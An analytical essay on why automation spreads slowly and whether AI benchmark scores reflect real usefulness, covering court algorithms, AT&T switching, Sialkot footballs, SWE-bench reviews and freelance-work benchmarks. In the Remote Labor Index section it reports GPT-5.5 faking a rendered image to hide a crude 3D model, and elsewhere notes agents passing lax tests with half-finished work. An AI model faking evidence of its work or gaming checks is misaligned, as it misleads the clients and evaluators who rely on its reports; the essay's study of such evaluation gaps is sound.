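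Nobody knows what a defendant held in jail would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this because the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have held, and the records of those released show how such people behave. The researchers could then estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did but had chosen which ones.

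On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm by using information it lacked. In a survey, these judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The other judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The other judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges had about as much experience as the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

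Judges' responses to recommendations also depend on things other than accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Their behavior soon returned to normal. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, as we would expect if judges feel safer when a recommendation already supports their decision.

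In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history, which the AI did not have, made their readings more accurate. The AI's predictions did not on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also treated them as independent of their own judgment, when both came from the same image. Trusting the AI more would therefore not have been enough to correct their mistakes. Some readers of mammograms made the opposite mistake and relied too heavily on the software's marks.

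Business forecasters do better than the judges. Their companies usually start with a statistical sales forecast and let managers correct it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews a study of five companies in which managers' forecasts accounted for about a quarter of the variation the model left unexplained. At a British drug company, large downward corrections improved the forecasts, while upward ones, especially small ones, made them worse. Managers probably make large cuts because they know something specific, such as the loss of a contract, and small increases out of optimism or to show their boss that they have reviewed the forecast.

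### Customers who learn they are talking to a machine

Customers who turn down a machine are deciding for themselves, unlike professionals, who usually decide on someone else's behalf. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment at a financial company in Asia that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%.

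The bot was the same in both cases, so no fault in it can explain the drop. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and they rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They may have misjudged it, but the sales figures can't show that this left them worse off, because the company was selling loans and a customer who hung up on the offer may not have lost anything. People also have good reason to end automated sales calls quickly, because a company that pays nothing to ring them can ring as often as it likes.

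Job applicants do want AI interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a separate test.

Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and they were 17% more likely to have started the job and still be in it a month later. They rated the experience about as highly as the other applicants did. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI, although about 5% of the people assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Recruiters asked beforehand had expected the AI to do worse, and they also misjudged how applicants would feel about it.

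The choice doesn't quite show that applicants prefer machines to people. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected it to be more patient or less judgemental. Applicants also knew, or could guess, that a human would still make the decision.

### Firms that called staff back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

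Many people took this as proof that the machine had failed, but Klarna kept using it, and by November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna did change how it treated the remaining customers. A machine that handles easy questions well can match the average satisfaction score of human agents even if it leaves a few people with complicated problems stuck. Klarna hasn't published figures that would show whether this happened. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to advertise its savings in 2024 and its service in 2025.

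The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a simpler mistake when it misjudged how much work a voice bot had left for its staff. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that it had not properly assessed how many people it needed. Neither side's account depends on customers disliking the bot, so the mistake belongs with the measured advantage in the adoption condition.

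### Paying extra for no driver

Some taxi customers pay more to ride in a driverless car, the reverse of the usual case. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi recorded nearly 90,000 fares in San Francisco. The average ride cost $20.43 with Waymo, which is driverless, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. With a 15% tip, the Uber ride would cost about $17.90, still about $2.50 less than Waymo.

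These riders' choices do reveal what they value, because they see both prices on their phones, pay the fare themselves and can go back to Uber tomorrow. So the ride without a driver is worth at least the difference in price to those who keep choosing it. The usual explanations are privacy, no obligation to chat and the same careful driving every time. A forecaster who compared the two services only on price and speed would have predicted few riders, and would have been wrong because those measures leave out qualities that favour the machine.

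The premium is weaker evidence about riders who didn't pay it. Waymo had few cars, so it could charge whatever its keenest customers would pay, and some of them were tourists paying for the novelty. If the premium survives as the fleet grows, the preference for driverless rides is more widespread. If Waymo has to match Uber's price to fill its cars, most riders don't care much who is driving.

### Is wanting a human a mistake?

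The last term in the adoption condition combines buyers who dislike a machine with buyers who are wrong about it. Testing whether the preference persists when buyers have accurate information would separate the two. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, came close to doing this in a survey of 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Given what AI could do at the time, respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations. When the survey described an AI that outperformed people at lower cost, support rose to 58%. For 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and religious leadership, people found automation morally repugnant however good the machine was.

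Much of the resistance is therefore a judgement about performance, and it should fade if the machines improve and people believe they have. But for someone who wants a human priest, the human is part of what she is asking for, and a machine with better sermons would not supply that. Her preference belongs with unmeasured quality. Surveys are a weak guide to how large such preferences are, because people can say a therapist should be human without giving anything up. The Philippine applicants might well have said they wanted human interviewers if someone had surveyed them first.

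Even buyers with no feelings about machines have reason to care whether a human or a machine does a job, because it can change how other people behave. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants privately saw a random number and were paid according to the number they reported, at the risk of an auditor catching and fining them for lying. Participants cheated about equally under human and machine auditors when they knew how the checking worked, but overstated their numbers significantly more under a machine when they didn't. A tax office or supermarket therefore has a sound reason to keep people on the job, although it might get the same result by explaining how the machine checks.

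It also matters who bears the consequences of the preference. A rider who pays extra to avoid a driver, or to have one, spends her own money. When a judge prefers her own judgement to the algorithm's, the people affected are defendants who go to jail and strangers who are robbed, and they get no benefit from her preference. The case for limiting overrides is much stronger there, but a ban would also stop the one judge in ten who improves on the algorithm. A court that recorded each judge's overrides could leave discretion with the judges who use it well. The researchers' method needs little more than the records courts already keep, as long as cases are assigned to judges more or less at random.

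## How long does automation take to spread when its quality is not in doubt?

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which came to run about 80% of American telephones, installed its first dial phones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, say AT&T was slow because it had arranged nearly everything it did around its operators, and because the machines weren't worth their cost in small towns. Fear of lawsuits and dislike of machines explain little of the delay. AT&T also had plenty of money, built its own equipment and tested automatic switching almost continuously from 1907.

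### Replacing the telephone operator

When a caller picked up the phone, a light came on in front of an operator. The operator asked for the number and usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other phone. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators looked up numbers and helped callers who couldn't get through.

Connecting calls by hand got harder as a city grew, because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of subscribers. A town with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible connections, while a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators in the city had to reach more of the switchboard and learn more exchange names, so each new subscriber cost more to serve than the last. In a 1930 memo, AT&T warned that at its current rate of growth it would soon need most of the young women in American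 cities as operators.

For the first 28 years, AT&T had no better machine to adopt. Its trials of mechanical switching in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service. Machines matched operators for speed and accuracy only in the late 1910s, and in 1917 AT&T advised its regional companies to install them in large cities.

The company also had to change almost everything that had involved operators. Customers needed phones with dials, new directories and lessons in dialling, which AT&T gave through newspapers, film previews and demonstrations. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, but dials had only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers so that people could dial the first three letters of the name. It also had to find new ways to time calls and handle emergencies, rewire its exchanges or put up new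 buildings, and get regulators to approve new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company can't easily make such changes one at a time. Each activity, such as billing, involves a task of its own plus call switching, which all the activities share. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an activity costs $1, less 10 cents for each of its two tasks that a machine does, and less another 15 cents if people do both tasks or machines do both. Doing everything by hand then costs 85 cents. If the company automates only the switching, it saves 10 cents but loses the 15-cent saving, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 65 cents, but the company has to pay for the machinery in every activity.

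### Sixty more years

Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it still took almost sixty years to convert them all. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression and a wartime shortage of copper slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross searched old newspapers for the date on which each city switched over, and found that size mattered most:

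| Cities ranked by population in 1910 | Share with some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 98% |
| 51 to 100 | 79% |
| 101 to 500 | 31% |
| All smaller cities in the study | 7% |

Automatic telephone exchanges saved the most where there were the most possible connections, so small towns had to wait until the equipment improved or the town grew. The last manual exchange served Santa Catalina Island in California, where about 2,000 people lived.

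AT&T was a monopoly for most of this period, and regulators limited its profits, so it may have had little reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that the rules rewarded investment in equipment, because the company could use that investment to justify higher prices. They also point out that Britain automated its exchanges between 1912 and 1976, and Australia between 1912 and 1991. But state monopolies ran the telephone networks in both countries, so the comparison can't show whether competition would have sped up automation.

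### What happened to the operators

AT&T's engineers expected machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross checked census records for smaller cities, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940, and report that the number of operators there fell by nearly 50%. Their estimate is on a logarithmic scale, however, and converts to a fall of about 36%. Operators still handled long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies. Across the cities in the census data, they made up 65% of telephone workers in 1920 and still 55% in 1940, when most of the network was on dial.

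In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that later generations of young women, who would once have taken operator jobs, were as likely to have work as before because clerical and service jobs grew. But women already working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

### Rebuilding factories around electric motors

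Power stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s, but electric motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1900. That figure comes from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Steam supplied about 80% of the power at that time, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%.

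David attributed the delay to the layout of the old factories. A steam factory had one huge engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network's account of David's paper, owners stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor left the building, shafts and belts unchanged. The big gains came from putting a small motor on each machine, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to tear down a steam plant that still worked. David argued that electric power therefore spread fastest in growing industries, which were building new factories anyway.

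The productivity gains arrived after the First World War, about forty years after the first power stations. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration in American manufacturing to a new kind of factory organised around electric power, which needed less capital and produced more per worker. Managers and the labour market were also changing in the 1920s, so motors probably don't explain all of the gains. Devine finds that electricity saved energy, but that the extra output from the same workers and equipment mattered more. An owner in 1900 who compared only the fuel bills of a motor and a steam engine would have missed this larger benefit.

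### A better way to cut footballs

Telephone exchanges and factories were expensive to rebuild, so it is hard to know how much of the delay was avoidable. A cheap tool makes a clearer test. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented one for the football makers of Sialkot, Pakistan, and reported on it in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017). Sialkot has 135 of these firms, which together make about 30 million balls a year.

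A standard football has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Hexagons fit together neatly but pentagons don't, so cutters wasted 20 to 24% of each sheet of pentagons. One of the researchers noticed a better pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory, and the team designed a die to match. The old die gave about 250 pentagons a sheet and the new one at least 272. This cut the total cost of a ball by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. The typical firm would save $413 a month and recover all the costs of adopting the die in 43 days.

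In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave 18 others $300 in cash and the remaining 79 nothing. They expected the die to catch on quickly and planned to study how it spread to the other firms. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked 18 of the firms why, ten gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. More than 90% of firms in Sialkot paid cutters for each ball, and the new die slowed them down. In later tests, cutters took 27% longer to cut a sheet with it. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so a practised cutter would have lost at most 8% of his hourly earnings, though he couldn't know that before he tried. The firm kept all the savings in material and could easily have made up his loss. Even if the die had doubled the time spent on pentagons,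 paying the cutter in full for the extra time would have added 0.15% to the cost of a ball, while the material saved was worth 0.98%.

Some cutters seem to have misled their bosses. One told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pentagons from a sheet, then told the owner he got "only 2 to 4". The owner asked for a demonstration, watched him cut 275 pentagons, and later adopted the die.

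In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded all of them about the die. At 15 firms chosen at random, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner they could use it. The cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes. Among firms that hadn't yet adopted the die, five of the 13 that got the offer adopted it within six months, and none of the 13 others did. If the offer had made no difference, the chance of all five being in the group that got it would have been about 2%.

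The payment probably did more than cover part of the cost of switching. Owners who refused the die were already giving up about $413 a month, so any hidden cost big enough to stop them would have been far larger than a single payment of this size. When Atkin and colleagues simulated such costs, a subsidy of this size raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points, unless owners had thought the die almost certain not to work. The actual increase was 32 points.

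Sialkot's cutters did not resist every new tool. In 1994 the firms started using a die that cut two pentagons at once. It saved no material, but it made cutters faster and so raised their earnings. All 14 owners who could remember how long adoption took said six months or less, and only one of 24 recalled any resistance.

### Signs that reorganisation is the obstacle

In all three industries, the first adopters had little to change. A handful of independent phone companies bought automatic switches before AT&T did, especially for rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard all night. Growing industries put motors into new factories. In Sialkot, the biggest early user of the new die was one of the largest firms in the city. It had not been given a die, but it bought 32 in the first 15 months and eventually used the die for all its production. It paid its cutters a monthly salary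 plus a bonus, so they lost nothing by working more slowly. An old firm can therefore adopt early if its existing arrangements happen to suit the new technology.

Dial service also spread one exchange at a time. Most smaller cities switched over in a single event, after which local callers dialled for themselves. When half of AT&T's telephones were on dial, some exchanges had switched and others had not. A 50% adoption figure can mean that half the sites use a machine for nearly everything and the rest don't have it, in which case the rest may still have to reorganise. It can also mean that every site uses the machine for half its work, as shops roughly do with self-checkouts. In that case the reorganisation is largely over and something else is limiting the machine's use.

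The advantage should also hold outside the laboratory. The researchers in Sialkot counted the pentagons cut from each sheet in the firms' cutting rooms and found an average of 275 with the new die and 248 with the old. In Michigan, by contrast, most of the projected savings from insulation did not occur.

### Was the advantage as large as it looked?

If a machine pays for itself only after the buyer has rebuilt the organisation, its advantage was smaller than the test suggested. In the made-up telephone example, a test of the switch alone would show a saving of 10 cents, but a company that installed it and changed nothing else would lose 5 cents. The other changes cost money too, so a buyer who takes them into account isn't being slow.

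This objection is right for most of AT&T's exchanges. Converting a small exchange would have cost more than it saved until the equipment got better or the town got bigger, so there was no adoption gap to explain. But anyone who looked only at results from big cities would have thought there was one that lasted for decades.

The objection fits a factory owner in 1900 with a sound steam plant, but over the next thirty years the electric motor proved more valuable than a comparison of fuel bills would have shown. Testing a machine in an organisation designed for its predecessor can overstate the buyer's gain this year and understate what a new competitor could do with it.

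The objection is weakest in Sialkot, where firms only had to change how they paid a few people. Six of the 18 owners who explained why they hadn't tied pay to the new die said that workers would then expect extra pay for every future change. But an owner whose cutter had told him the die saved almost nothing couldn't properly weigh that cost against the savings. The savings he was giving up were worth about a tenth of his profits, by the researchers' figures.

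## Do AI test scores measure what users want from the work?

Anyone in Sialkot could check the new die's advantage by counting pentagons. The quality of code, reports and medical advice is harder to measure, so buyers and forecasters rely on the benchmark scores that AI companies publish with each new model. Several groups have recently compared such scores with the judgments of people who would have to use the work, and have usually found that the scores overstate its quality.

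### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent reads a problem's description and changes the code, and it earns the point if the result passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) also has to read the change and decide whether to merge it into the software.

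In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that added this step. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 of the problems. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated tests had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. METR included the failed changes to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. Those changes covered 27 problems, and METR found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them.

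METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a machine had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of these fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Many of the refusals must therefore have been over details that maintainers disagree about.

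The table applies METR's averages to 100 attempts. The last row divides the agents' merge rate by the human merge rate to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency.

| Per 100 attempts | AI agents | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 56 | 100 |
| Maintainers would merge | 21 | 68 |
| Merge rate relative to human fixes | about 32 | 100 |

The merge rate is 34.9 points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

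Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the software. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Those faults may not matter to someone who wants a bug fixed today, but they do matter to a maintainer who has to change the same code next year. The later Claude models improved in stages. Claude Opus 4 often passed tests that its predecessor had failed, and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

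METR doesn't present this result as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises after getting comments, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, but they also ignored the normal rule that a change must include its own tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers one benchmark and no model from 2026. It also found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but that result mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

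A buyer can gain much more from an agent if developers can revise its rejected changes. Suppose a developer's fix costs a firm $200, an agent's attempt costs $5, and checking a change takes half an hour of a developer's time, or $50. A manager who trusts the test score expects the agent to fix 56 of every 100 problems, saving $11,200 for $500. If developers check those 56 changes and accept 21, the firm saves $4,200 and spends $3,300, for a gain of $900. If each check takes 45 minutes, the firm loses $500. If checks take half an hour and developers can make each of the 35 rejected changes acceptable with another half-hour's work, the firm gains $6,150, although the benchmark score is the same in every case.

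### Tests that are themselves wrong

The tests can also misjudge the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended after finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

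The faults affect scores in both directions. Some tests require a particular way of writing the code that the instructions never mention, so they fail good work. Others barely check the requested feature, so they pass half-finished work. The engineers named this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review found it in only 4.1%.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses about the unstated requirements or earlier exposure to the answers may explain others. Much of the rise may have been real, but the audit doesn't show how much, and a buyer couldn't tell from the score.

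### Better than a professional, but rarely accepted

Two benchmarks try to measure paid work directly, and their results seem to contradict each other.

OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from dozens of occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and social workers. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

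Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already done, such as animated adverts, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. GPT-5.5 passed on 15 of the 240 projects (6.25%).

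Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so the difference must come mainly from the jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found the tasks in both benchmarks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but say that even high scores wouldn't show that AI can do a whole digital profession. The freelance projects are closer to whole jobs than GDPval's tasks are, and a client may reject a project because of one bad part. If a machine does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 85% of the time, all ten will be acceptable only about 20% of the time.

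But this can't be the whole explanation. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from one of the two groups behind the index, found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The kind of work seems to matter more. Models finish some digital art and coding in minutes but can't reliably transcribe music or play-test a video game, tasks a skilled person does quickly. Of the projects the first agents tested failed, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had faulty files, with some failing in more than one way.

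Scores on the index are rising fast. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and by late October Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by a single project, which is weak evidence that it is better. Opus 5.5 also tops Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, an outside version of GDPval, with a rating of 1866. The rating compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how often an expert would choose the model's work over a professional's.

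Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge. The center tuned the judge until it accepted 3.3% of projects from several earlier models, matching the human graders. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human graders did, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, against a true figure of 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model was a crude, misshapen block.

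The index may also understate how much work clients would hand over. It measures whether the machine matches a $200 freelancer, but some clients would be happy with something worse for $10, as many buyers of translation were. But Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent all of it each time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, plus the cost of paying someone to find the good ones.

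### When people use the answers

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score what the machine produces without a person's help. A test of medical advice also needs to measure whether a patient can get the right answer from the machine and act on it.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models help people make medical decisions. The study gave 1,298 people invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used whatever sources they liked. Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without them. The models chose the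 right next step 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time.

Users often left out symptoms that mattered, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when the model offered it. A benchmark that starts with a complete list of symptoms skips the hard part, which is gathering them. The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what is missing. Some benchmarks now measure this. One from Scale Labs tests whether agents notice missing information and ask useful questions, and the best model scores about 80%.

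The people in the study were also pretending to be ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Measures of output from ordinary work can mislead much as test scores can. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public code for its programming tool, Codex. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to write each accepted change. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later. The size of the rise is uncertain because the 2% represents only two of 101 days, and the highest of the three estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest.

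Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less, or built something else, and longer changes aren't necessarily more valuable.

Another 2026 study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer did double, and the company didn't undo a larger share of them. That is reassuring about quality, though a badly written change can survive for years because nobody wants to touch it.

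Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't keep pace with coding activity either. At 180%, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra activity may have improved the software in ways that downloads don't reflect, but some of the extra code may be waiting for review. A forecaster who measured AI's usefulness by coding activity would estimate up to six times as much growth as one who counted releases.

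### Why averages hide the weak spots

All these tests report averages, but a model can answer one question perfectly and get a very similar one badly wrong. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows how this unevenness can make an accurate average misleading.

In Gans's model, every possible task is a point on a line. The AI has the right answer at some points and estimates the rest from the nearest known answers on either side. Its errors are small close to a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Users bring it tasks from anywhere on the line and can't see where the gaps are.

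Long gaps cover more of the line, so more of the user's tasks fall into them. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with two repeating spans, one of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres. Somebody crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can safely cross an average of 6 metres would be right to stay off the bridge, even though it looks safe from the engineer's 5-metre average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

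The same arithmetic applies when a company buys a machine to answer customers' questions. Suppose the machine saves $12 a question and each wrong answer costs $200, so it pays for itself if it is wrong less than 6% of the time. It is wrong on 2% of questions about deliveries and 8% of questions about refunds. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 5%, which implies a gain of $2 a question. But 80% of the questions customers ask are about refunds, so the true error rate is 6.8% and the company loses $1.60 a question.

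If the company knew where the machine was weak, it could use it only for questions about deliveries. It would gain $8 on each of those, or $1.60 averaged over all questions, even though the machine loses money when it answers everything. If a new version made half as many errors of each kind, it would be worth using for every question, with an average gain of $5.20. An estimate based on the benchmark would still be too high, at $7, because the weak spot, though smaller, would still affect four customers in five.

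Gans derives a general rule for gaps of random length. If there are on average λ known points per unit of the line, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The average error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so users meet an average error of 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap implies. If q is the largest average error at which the machine is still worth using, a user who can't see the gaps should adopt it only when q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see them always gains something, because some tasks are always close to a known point. Doubling λ halves the errors, but users still meet twice the error that the average gap implies.

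Gans's model is theoretical and doesn't measure the gaps in any actual benchmark. Two of its assumptions may not hold. Companies train their models on the questions people ask most, so the gaps may be smaller where demand is highest. Benchmark designers also don't always give strong and weak areas equal weight. Some choose tasks because machines fail on them, so the machine does worse on the test than it will for users. The model still shows that a buyer needs to know which kinds of task a benchmark contains, and in what proportions, before using its average. Tests that scored translations one sentence at a time, or used scans from only one hospital, left out the conditions in which the machines did worse.

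### What a better evaluation would record

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, by Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), collects 28 cases in which AI systems scored well but then disappointed their users. The causes include scoring something only because it is easy to measure, testing once when the effect depends on months of use, and reporting an average that hides a badly served group. Mondal and Bhardwaj searched for such cases, so the collection can't show how common they are, but it suggests what else an evaluation could measure.

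The most direct measure is whether the person responsible for the work accepts it. Human work has to be judged under the same conditions, as METR did with 47 human-written fixes. Without them, METR would have compared the agents with a 100% pass rate, which people don't achieve either. Having three evaluators judge each of 240 projects would take 360 hours per model, at half an hour per judgement. Acceptance also depends on the judges' taste and on what they would have had to pay for the alternative.

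Evaluators could also record how long people spend checking and correcting the work, and how long they would have taken to do it themselves. METR asked its maintainers for both. If checking takes as long as doing the job, a machine that is right 90% of the time saves no time. Timing is easy when the work is already done on a computer, but people in a study tend to check more carefully than they will six months later. If checking time falls, the machine may have proved reliable, or people may have stopped checking carefully. Evaluators could tell which by planting a few known errors among the results.

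Measuring the worst errors takes the most data. One hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's own tests but missed 67% of cases in use and raised alerts for 18% of patients. If serious errors are rarer than this, a few hundred cases without one can't rule them out, as in the prescription example. Showing that they occur less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 consecutive cases without one, or 500 hours of checking at ten minutes a case. Gans suggests reporting the worst result for any cluster of similar tasks alongside the average, which would direct some of that checking to weak areas. Even so, some mistakes, such as a missed cancer, come to light only years later.

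Software can easily log whether people come back to the machine after a trial. The logs mean little if an employer has made the machine compulsory, and volunteers in experiments have abandoned formulas that outperformed them, so an evaluator needs to know how well people do after they stop using the machine. Mondal and Bhardwaj would also measure what people can do before and after using the machine, including what they can do without it. A programmer might use an assistant every day and gradually get worse at programming. A study like this takes months, though, and the company will probably have replaced the model before the study ends.

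The last measure is what people will pay. An evaluator could offer customers the same job done by a person or by the machine, vary the two prices, and see where they switch. Their choices would reflect qualities that nobody thought to score, and would show when cheaper work is good enough, which the Remote Labor Index misses. Like any revealed preference, this is informative only if the choice is real and the people paying are the ones who benefit.

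### Who would pay for it

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that a test question helps to compare models only if it is about as hard as the best of them can manage. As models improve, the easy questions no longer distinguish them, and writing harder ones takes experts, who are scarce and expensive. On the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the top three models score 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1%, with margins of error of around half a point. The benchmark can no longer show which of them is best, let alone whether a maintainer would want their code.

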